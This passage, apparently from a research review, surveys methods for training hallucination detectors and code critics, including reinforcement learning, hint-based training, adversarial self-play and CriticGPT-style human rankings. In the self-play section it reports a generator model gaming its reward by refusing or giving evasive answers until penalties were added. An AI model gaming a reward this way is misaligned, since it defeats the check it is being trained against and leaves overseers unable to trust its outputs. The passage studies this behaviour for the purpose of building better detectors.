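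Reinforcement learning makes better use of scarce labels. Su and colleagues repeated the 7B experiment with a third of the training data, and the average task score was 53.5 for reinforcement learning and 47.8 for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with a third of the labels also did better than fine-tuning with all of them. On PsiloQA, a synthetic dataset, a model trained with RL4HS scored 75.5 and a fine-tuned one scored 73.0.

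Some of what RL4HS learns carries over between tasks. When Su and colleagues trained the 7B model on two RAGTruth tasks and tested it on the third, the model outperformed GPT-4o-mini and came close to the version trained on all three. However, the same six models generated the responses for every task, and annotators followed the same general scheme, so the held-out task was only partly new.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

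Before doing any training, Su and colleagues ran each model up to 100 times on the same text and used the human labels to pick the verdict with the highest span-F1. With a single attempt, reasoning gave Qwen2.5-7B no advantage over answering directly. With more attempts, its best verdict improved greatly, and much more when it reasoned first. The results were similar for three other Qwen models.

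This suggests that the untrained model can already find many of the errors, but does so unreliably. Suppose it produces the correct list in one attempt out of 20. The chance of at least one success is then 56% in 16 attempts and 99% in 100. GRPO depends on these successes because it can only reinforce what the model produces. If training makes the successful line of reasoning more common, the model's first attempt becomes more like the best of many attempts before training. On this view, the labels mostly teach the model which of its existing ways of checking a text to use.

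The test does not prove this, however. The best of 100 varied guesses will be better than the best of 100 similar ones, even if the model cannot identify the right one. Reasoning makes the verdicts more varied, so part of the improvement with K could be luck. Picking the best verdict also requires the labels, which a detector in use does not have. The trained detector provides better evidence, because it makes only one attempt per text and still scores far above the untrained model.

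### A reward with separate parts

A single span-F1 score does not distinguish a misplaced boundary from a missed error. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with separate measures to train a detector that checks statements about images. One measures how well each predicted span overlaps with its matching true span. Another compares the number of predicted spans, n, with the true number, m, using exp(−(n − m)² / m). The reward is the product of the two, plus a bonus for naming the right type of error, and is zero if the output has the wrong format.

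In the bridge example, the verdict "in 1923" shares 4 of its 7 characters with one true span and misses the other, so its average overlap is 0.29. It lists one span instead of two, which gives a factor of 0.61. The product is 0.17, about half the span-F1 reward of 0.33, so this reward penalizes the missed error more heavily.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training labels, using the known correct answers to each question. After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, an 8B model's average F1 on four sets of image questions and descriptions rose from 36.9 to 64.0, compared with 58.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. This F1 gives credit for partly matching spans, so it is not comparable with span-F1 on RAGTruth. Jin and colleagues do not report a score after fine-tuning alone, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown. Leaving out the bonus for error types lowered the score to 61.3, even though the test measures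 only where the errors are.

### Hints for difficult texts

GRPO learns nothing from a text if every attempt at it fails, since all the rewards are then zero. Sampling more attempts makes a success more likely, but it also wastes computation on easy texts where every attempt succeeds. Dong and colleagues designed SOPO, their method of training with hints from a larger model, to deal with this problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 on 5,090 RAGTruth examples with supervised fine-tuning and on another 10,000 with reinforcement learning:

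1. The detector reasons and lists the hallucinated passages, and a program computes the span-F1.
2. If the score is below 0.6, a teacher model with 80 billion parameters responds in 60% of cases. Its prompt includes the correct answer but forbids it to reveal that answer. The teacher points out the first faulty step and asks a question about the source text.
3. The detector tries again, for up to six turns in total.
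4. The reward is the average score over all turns, multiplied by 1 − 0.2(k − 1), where k is the number of turns. GRPO then compares the rewards of eight such conversations.

Suppose the detector first answers "in 1923", gets a hint, and then lists both errors. Its scores of 0.33 and 1.00 average 0.67, and the 0.8 multiplier reduces the reward to 0.53. A conversation that ends after the single verdict "carries trams" earns 0.87. The detector therefore has a reason to do well on its first turn and cannot gain by answering badly to get a hint. This matters because it has only one turn and no teacher in the test.

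| Training of Qwen3-4B-2507 | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
| GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
| GRPO with class-aware scaling | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 83.9 |
| SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 84.8 |

SOPO raises span-F1 by 4.6 points over supervised fine-tuning, while response-level F1 hardly changes. As with RL4HS, the improvement is in locating errors. It comes from higher precision, since the SOPO detector finds about as much of the hallucinated text as the fine-tuned one but marks much less correct text as hallucinated.

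Dong and colleagues ran each trained detector on the test set ten times. SOPO's average lead over GRPO was 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 6.6. This interval covers variation between test examples and between runs of the same detector, but not variation between training runs, because they trained each detector only once. A version of SOPO that used about as much training computation as GRPO still led by 3.5 points.

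SOPO's gain over GRPO varied by model, from only 0.4 points with an older 8B model to 1.9 with a 1.7B model and 3.1 with the 4B model.

The form of the hint matters as well. Dong and colleagues trained the 4B model with several kinds:

| Hint | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and question | 63.3 |
| Question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and question, may reveal facts from the answer | 61.7 |
| Short instruction, such as to check the numbers again | 60.8 |
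| None (GRPO) | 60.2 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |

Hints that revealed part of the answer produced higher rewards early in training but a lower score on the test. The detector probably learned to use the revealed facts rather than find the errors itself. The differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be due to chance.

The teacher does not need to be a better detector than the student. When a 4B model gave the hints, the score was 62.2, only about a point lower than with the 80B teacher. The 80B teacher itself scores 39.9 on the same test when it detects hallucinations alone. It can give useful hints because it sees the human labels, so SOPO largely passes on human feedback in a more detailed form.

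Dong and colleagues also tested whether the detector could learn by imitation. The 80B model wrote out reasoning for the 10,000 examples, again with the correct answers in its prompt, and the fine-tuned 4B model learned to reproduce it. The 4B model's span-F1 fell from 58.7 to 50.1, even though the same teacher and labels had helped when it learned from its own attempts. The written reasoning may have justified the known answers without showing how to find them.

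### Two ways of averaging

The reported scores of RL4HS (55.9) and SOPO (63.3) are not directly comparable. Su and colleagues compute span-F1 for each task and average the three results, while Dong and colleagues pool the characters from all tasks first, which gives more weight to tasks with more hallucinated text. Su and colleagues also used 875 question-answering examples instead of the official 900. Dong and colleagues estimate that the 7B RL4HS detector would score 56.9 with pooling, and SOPO scores 61.9 when the three task scores are averaged, so the gap is about 6 points by either method. The two detectors also started from different models, so this gap does not measure the value of the hints.

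On the pooled measure, both sizes of RL4HS score below LettuceDetect's 58.9. Reasoning and a span-F1 reward thus improve a generative detector, but it can still score below a token classifier that was trained on the same spans and takes much less compute.

### Results on other datasets

Dong and colleagues tested their RAGTruth-trained detectors on four other datasets, running each detector ten times:

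| Dataset | Measure | GRPO | Class-aware scaling | SOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA (English) | Span-F1 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | Span-F1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 72.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| HaluEval | Accuracy | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

SOPO has the highest average on all four, but its lead over class-aware scaling is statistically clear only on Math-Shepherd and HaluEval. The version trained with less computation has no clear lead over class-aware scaling on any of them. Class-aware scaling does better here than on RAGTruth, beating GRPO by 2.7 points on LLM-AggreFact and 1.7 on HaluEval. A detector that flags too little on RAGTruth may under-flag even more on unfamiliar text.

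The Math-Shepherd scores are high partly because of how Dong and colleagues chose examples from the dataset, which contains step-by-step maths solutions with a label for each step. They sampled 1,000 solutions, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge every step, and kept only the 614 for which its judgements matched all the labels. This removed wrong labels, but probably also many of the errors that are hardest for a model to detect.

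The table shows which kind of reinforcement learning carries over best. Because it omits the untrained and fine-tuned models, it doesn't show how much of the skill was there before training, or whether reinforcement learning carries over better than supervised fine-tuning. The PsiloQA result is still encouraging, because SOPO's 73.9 is between the 73.0 and 75.5 that Su and colleagues obtained by training a 7B model on PsiloQA itself, though the models differ and the test sets may not be identical.

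## Training a detector against a model that writes harder hallucinations

The hints in SOPO help when all of a detector's attempts at a text fail. Synthetic falsehoods create the opposite problem, because a detector may soon catch them every time. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 therefore train a second model to write falsehoods that the detector still misses.

### Why easy falsehoods stop helping

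Under GRPO, a detector learns from a text only if its attempts earn different rewards. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the detector is right with probability p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that all G attempts earn the same reward as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, this works out as follows:

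| Chance that one verdict is right | Chance of no update |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Mixed groups also produce smaller updates as they become more one-sided. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of attempts in the group and k is the number that are correct. This factor is 0.50 when four of eight attempts are correct and 0.33 when seven are.

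*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, replaces prompts that the model always gets right with other sampled prompts. This works only while harder prompts remain, and the ones the model always gets right become steadily more common during training. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limit. Its loss for a label is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, so the loss falls from 0.69 when p is 50% to 0.01 when p is 99%.

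*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, notes that synthetic errors reflect the procedure that created them, so a detector that does well on them may still miss natural ones. If a generator mostly changes dates, for example, a detector can catch most of its errors just by checking dates.

### One model in two roles

*Hallucination Self-Play*, published in July 2026, uses two copies of the same base model, one as the detector and one as the generator.

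1. Supervised fine-tuning on RAGTruth's human-marked spans gives the detector its basic skill.
2. The generator receives a question and related passages from HotpotQA, a dataset that also includes reference answers. Its prompt asks for a plausible but incorrect answer and leaves the type of error open.
3. The detector stays fixed while the generator trains with GRPO. The detector judges each answer ten times, and the generator earns more when the detector misses more often.
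4. The generator then stays fixed and writes new answers. A program keeps those that earn a positive reward. The original base model writes faithful answers to balance them, and the program filters these using the reference answers.
5. The detector trains with GRPO on both kinds of answer, earning 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
6. The cycle repeats from step 3 with the improved detector.

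The generator's reward for a hallucination is 1 − c, where c is the fraction of the detector's ten trials in which it catches the hallucination. Two catches give a reward of 0.8, and ten give 0. The reward is also 0 if the detector never catches the hallucination.

This exception comes from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained one model to both set and solve programming tasks. A task that the model never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from. Hallucination detection has a further reason for the exception, since an answer that the detector never flags may be true.

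The reward is highest, at 0.9, when the detector catches a hallucination in one of ten trials. Such a hallucination is harder than the ones the detector learns most from. At a 10% catch rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time. But these examples may become more useful as the detector improves.

### Loopholes in the reward

The easiest way to write an answer that the detector does not flag is to write a true one. The program labels everything from the generator as hallucinated, so true answers would teach the detector to flag sound text. To prevent this, an answer must pass at least one of two checks to earn a reward:

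- The answer check looks for the reference answer, and the generated answer passes if it is missing. A program searches for the exact words, and the base model looks for variants such as abbreviations.
- The new-entity check looks for named entities, such as people and places, that appear in neither the question nor the passages. The generated answer passes if it has at least one.

With these checks in place, the generator began to refuse questions or answer them vaguely. Such replies pass the answer check because they leave out the reference answer, and they contain little for the detector to flag. For example, an evasive reply to a question about when a certain English chemist died names the chemist, William Crookes, but gives no year. The researchers added a penalty of −1 for these trivial answers. They use a keyword search to find refusals and the base model to identify evasive replies.

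The table applies these rules to invented answers to the question "When did the bridge open?" The passage gives 1932 as the opening year and does not mention a designer or trams.

| Generator's answer | Catches in ten trials | Outcome of the checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1923" | 10 | Passes, "1932" is missing | 0 |
| "It opened in 1932 to a design by Anna Berg" | 2 | Passes, the name is new | 0.8 |
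| "It opened in 1932" | 1 | Fails both | 0 |
| "It opened some time ago" | 1 | Trivial | −1 |
| "It opened in 1932 and carries trams" | 2 | Fails both | 0 |

The last answer is a real hallucination, but it gets no reward because it contains the correct year and "trams" is not a named entity. The checks therefore exclude some hallucinations that a detector needs to learn to catch.

The researchers tested the safeguards by removing them from a version that used a 4B model. They scored 500 held-out examples for each variant and inspected ten of the generated answers by hand.

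| Variant | Real hallucinations among ten | Average reward | Answers kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| No answer or entity check | 0 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

With only ten answers, a score of nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and zero out of ten with a rate of up to about 31%. The gap between nine and seven could therefore be chance, though the gap between nine and zero is too large for that.

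The average reward of 1.000 does not fit the published formula. With ten trials, the highest possible reward is 0.9, and an answer that the detector never catches should earn 0. The average would make sense if uncaught answers earned the full 1 − 0, so the researchers may have also removed the rule that gives such answers 0. If so, the experiment overstates how much the two checks achieve on their own.

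### Gains from self-play

The table shows response-level results on RAGTruth, averaged over its three tasks. The plain detectors list hallucinated passages directly, while the reasoning detector first writes out its reasoning.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 77.4 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| The same after one round of self-play | 80.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
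| Plain Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 74.3 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| The same after one round of self-play | 77.2 | 80.2 | 78.4 |
| Reasoning Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on RAGTruth labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

The gain for the plain Qwen detector is small. The published rates imply that it caught about 20 more of the 943 hallucinated test responses and raised about seven more false alarms. Its F1 rose by 2.1 points on answers to questions and 2.6 on summaries but did not change on business overviews, where it was already 91.5. The test errors come from ordinary model responses, so some of what the detector learned from synthetic falsehoods carried over to natural ones.

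The reasoning detector gained more but started from a lower score. After three rounds it matched GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 when prompted to reason, but was still more than four points below the plain detector's score before self-play. Most of its gain came from business overviews, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4, although self-play used only questions and answers. On answers to questions, F1 rose by just 1.4 points, and precision fell from 72.0 to 66.7 as recall increased. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more text as hallucinated.

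None of these RAGTruth results shows whether the generator needs to adapt. The researchers tested that with Qwen3-4B on LLM-AggreFact, comparing the evolving generator with a fixed one while keeping the amount of reinforcement learning the same. Scores are macro-F1:

| Generator | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

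The two generators were about equally useful in the first round. In the second, the fixed generator made the detector almost ten points worse, with the largest drops on summaries of news and meetings. A lack of new information could explain a plateau, but not a drop that large. The detector may have adapted too closely to the fixed generator's habits. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because true answers mislabeled as hallucinations would make up more of the remaining hard examples as the detector improves. The researchers report only one result per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

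A fixed training set can still produce a better detector if it is varied enough. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens on such a set, and it averages 86.8 on the same eleven datasets, although the model is twice as large and had a much stronger teacher.

### Supervision from outside the loop

People supplied much of the information behind these results, although the researchers describe them as achieved "without external supervision". They trained the plain detector on human-marked spans from RAGTruth. They trained the reasoning detector on reasoning attempts, and a program kept only the attempts that found every marked span. HotpotQA's reference answers help check both the false answers and the faithful ones, and a separate model identifies the named entities. The 4B detector also started from reasoning written by another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

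The loop doesn't need people to label the new examples or a frontier model to supply labels or reasoning. But it still builds on existing human feedback, and it needs questions with known answers.

### Other adaptive opponents

This kind of training is easier in mathematics because a program can often check whether an error matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to insert errors into solutions and another to find them. To confirm that an altered step was wrong, they had a solver finish the problem several times from the original step and from the altered one. They accepted the alteration if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This project also began with human labels, along with text written by GPT-4.

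The critic's average score on ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty steps, rose from 70.8 to 76.8 after one round. By then the error-writing model fooled it only 13.2% of the time, and another round against that model lowered the score to 72.0 because the errors were too easy, as they had been with the fixed generator. Chen and colleagues instead collected errors by running the same model against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on the errors from both rounds raised its score to 77.7.

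Training the error-writing model also required checking that its alterations were valid. When Chen and colleagues left failed alterations out of the training, only 12.1% of the model's altered steps spoiled the solution, down from 21.5% before any adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) gave their generator the full reward for a wrong step that fooled the detector and a penalty for a correct step. A program compared each step with a reference solution to decide whether it was wrong. Half of the detector's training examples were correct steps, and the rest came from current and earlier generators so that the detector would still catch older kinds of error. Using the detector to guide other models raised their accuracy on maths problems by 3.4 points over the strongest baseline, but this does not directly measure detection.

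Two other projects give one of the models the correct answer. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model that argues for false answers sees the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it. *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, by Zou, Wei and colleagues, gives the correct answer to the model that diagnoses errors. That model's diagnoses helped Qwen3-4B correct 66% of faulty solutions, compared with 42% when it used an untrained model's diagnoses. A detector in use doesn't have the correct answer, so this result is little evidence of how well a model can detect hallucinations without it.

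Detecting fake news is closer to the usual task because the errors are factual. In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a generator rewrite real articles with false details and trained a small classifier to tell the rewritten articles from the real ones. After each round, the generator received a written critique listing suspicious words, reasons for detection and suggestions for improvement. A control used the same number of fake articles from a fixed generator. The table gives AUROC for classifiers that could consult other news articles.

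| Generator used in training | Fixed, main test | Adaptive, main test | Fixed, GPT-5.3 articles | Adaptive, GPT-5.3 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.3 | 75.1 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.9 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 69.6 |

The advantage of the adaptive generator also held for articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. However, the adaptive generator had access to real articles as examples of style. Without them, the classifiers trained with it scored 71.9, 65.4 and 72.0 on the main test, about the same on average as those trained with the fixed generator. If the fixed generator had no such access, the advantage may come from better imitation of news style rather than from adapting to the classifier.

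A detector can also learn to find natural hallucinations from a fixed set of synthetic ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on hallucinations that a model had inserted into scientific peer reviews found all 20 real ones in a set of 1,161 reviews. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. The fixed training set was enough for high recall here but not for high precision.

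## Critics trained on human rankings, and people working with them

People can also write the difficult errors that a detector needs for training. In 2024, OpenAI paid contractors to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It used the results to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer. A critique contains several comments that each quote a passage and explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT learns from their ratings and its mistakes were becoming harder to notice.

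Most of the evidence on CriticGPT concerns bugs in code, not hallucinations. But the training method only requires answers that contain a known error, so it could be applied to prose too.

### How CriticGPT learns from rankings

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug. In one example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The edited version returns n references to a single list, so changing one of them changes them all.
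2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one based on their own description. They score each from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They also rate whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, includes a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or describes a problem that does not exist.
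4. A reward model learns to predict the ranking by overall quality.
5. Reinforcement learning with PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In the second step, a person takes the role of the adaptive generator in self-play. McAleese and colleagues updated the critic twice during the project. Contractors had to fool the current version, so an early version of CriticGPT had to miss many of the bugs.

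Planted bugs make the rankings more reliable. To compare two critiques of ordinary code, a contractor has to work out whether the code has a serious bug, whether each comment is correct, and whether both critiques missed something. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of ordinary low-rated code was better, but they agreed more when the code had a planted bug and they could read a description of it. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about questions such as whether it contained a nitpick.

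Planting a bug also ensures that at least one of the four critiques in a group identifies it, because one comes from the contractor's own description.

Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to ratings by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent rankings produced a worse reward model. The critics may also have had less to learn from, because many unedited answers have no serious bug. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

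### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search that runs when the critic is in use:

1. A program makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the answer. It samples four versions and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest.
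2. It makes the critic add another comment to each of these two, again in four versions, and keeps the best two of the eight. It does this three times, which brings the total to 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
3. From all 28, it chooses the critique with the highest value of r + λm, where r is the reward model's score, m is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each passage.

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a score of 0.7. Without a bonus, the program chooses the shorter one. With a bonus of λ = 0.2 per comment, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so it chooses the longer one. The standard version of CriticGPT uses a bonus that gives four comments on average, and other settings give two, three or five. Changing the bonus does not require retraining, but McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best ratings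 for training ChatGPT.

### Results on planted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues used two test sets. One contained planted bugs that they held out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem.

On the planted bugs, the researchers compared the models with contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. Both CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT caught many more bugs than the contractors, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They estimate that pretraining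 alone would need roughly 30 times the compute to produce the gain CriticGPT got from its training.

The advantage was smaller on natural bugs. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% would mean no preference.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% |

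These bugs are easier for people by design, because a person had already caught each of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about natural bugs that people miss, where a critic would be most useful.

Raters can also prefer a critique for reasons other than the bugs it catches. Without the search, CriticGPT wrote fewer comprehensive critiques of natural bugs than ChatGPT did, although its comments were more often correct. It had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received much more training. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained more similarly, CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious complaints. That comparison is the best evidence that the rankings themselves improved detection.

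McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels alone to predict whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The comparison favours the critics, because they can list several suspected problems and this measure does not penalize false alarms. Even so, the critics evidently detected many bugs that the classifier missed.

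### Invented bugs and human-machine teams

Some of CriticGPT's comments are useful and others are useless. In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a file in a directory such as "/safedir2" would pass the check. It also warned that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not ask for anything else.

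On natural bugs, ChatGPT's critiques contained the most nitpicks and invented bugs, CriticGPT's contained fewer, and human critiques contained far fewer than either. An invented bug is itself a hallucination, and it can mislead the person the critic is supposed to help. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

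McAleese and colleagues tested teams by giving contractors a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They were also about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms. No search setting gave CriticGPT alone as good a balance between comprehensiveness and invented bugs.

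In another experiment, on harder problems, critiques from an early model did not significantly help contractors judge which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem worked. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were difficult to tell apart, but sampled only one critique for each solution, so a critic with more computation might do better.

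### Successors to CriticGPT

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reviewer can read a whole project and run the code, whereas CriticGPT was given only a short block of code. With the same access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further.

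The reviewer accepts a somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It should show a comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost that catching the bug saves, V is the cost of checking the comment and F is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose V is 1 and F is 4. A bug that would cost 10 is worth reporting if p is above 36%, while one that would cost 3 is worth reporting only above 71%.

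Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used to train other models should instead catch as many errors as possible, since false alarms matter less when no person has to read them. A checker that works well for training may therefore serve users poorly.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex. A change shows that the programmer took the comment seriously, but it does not prove that the comment was correct. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", since teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

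Other successors replace human rankings with automatic rewards. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a second model uses the critic's feedback to revise its program, and the critic learns from whether the revised program runs correctly. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic of maths solutions for a correct verdict and for feedback that leads to a better solution.

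Critics can develop the ability to detect errors separately from the ability to give useful feedback. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to tell right solutions from wrong ones and then to give useful feedback. In one example, the critic could detect an error after the first stage, but its feedback was poor and the revised solution was still wrong. The accuracy of revised answers is therefore an unreliable measure of detection. *ReCrit* (2026) raised a 4B model's average accuracy after critique from 38.2% to 51.5%, but this gain mostly reflects better use of feedback during revision.

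These automatic rewards require either a known answer or a program that can be run. Human rankings need neither, so they can still be used for open-ended text.

### From code to prose

McAleese and colleagues tested whether CriticGPT, which had trained only on critiques of code, could also find problems in other kinds of answers. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

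Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Picking out faulty answers is a detector's job, so that part of the gain is real. But some reviewers may have believed a problem that CriticGPT invented, which would inflate the figure. The test also counts every kind of serious flaw without showing how many were false statements, so it is good evidence that the critic works outside code but weaker evidence that it detects hallucinations.

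An earlier OpenAI paper, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques.

### Dividing fact-checking between people and a model

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied false statements in ordinary chatbot answers, using 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict was treated as correct.

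The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining attempts that produced this verdict as the model's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable attempts produce the verdict "accurate", the confidence is 61%.

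People judged the 280 sentences in place of the model where its confidence was 62% or lower. These raters were online workers without special training in fact-checking. The table gives accuracy, using the majority verdict when several people rated a sentence.

| Who decides | The 280 low-confidence sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
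| People for low confidence, model for the rest | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the model's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate where it was unsure. Letting them decide 15% of the sentences corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure it.

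This division of work depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. In 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried a similar method with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using eight sets of questions covering factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception. People and the model together were 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was not a reliable way to identify those questions.

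Xu and colleagues left out a ninth set, SimpleQA Verified, because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of its short factual questions correctly, leaving almost no room for improvement. The majority answer from people was correct 81.7% of the time. This suggests that untrained raters can add little to newer models on simple facts, although answering a question is a different task from checking a statement.

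### Over-reliance on model help

Jain and colleagues also tested which kinds of help make people more accurate. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the model's output, and a tenth group worked without help. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The study does not report the last figure directly, but it follows from the other published averages.

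| What raters saw | All sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The model's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Neither warnings that the output could be misleading nor a bonus for accuracy prevented this. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also made people less accurate when the model was wrong, while a verdict alone had no clear effect.

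Search results with selected quotes were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The study tested nine kinds of help, so this one result could be due to chance. A real effect is plausible, though, because a model that draws the wrong conclusion may still have found useful evidence. Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7% accuracy).

Another group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict. They did not over-rely on these, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly lower than without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because they were so long. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

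Evidence is also safer than explanations when people check an answer against a supplied text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify details that a model had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success.

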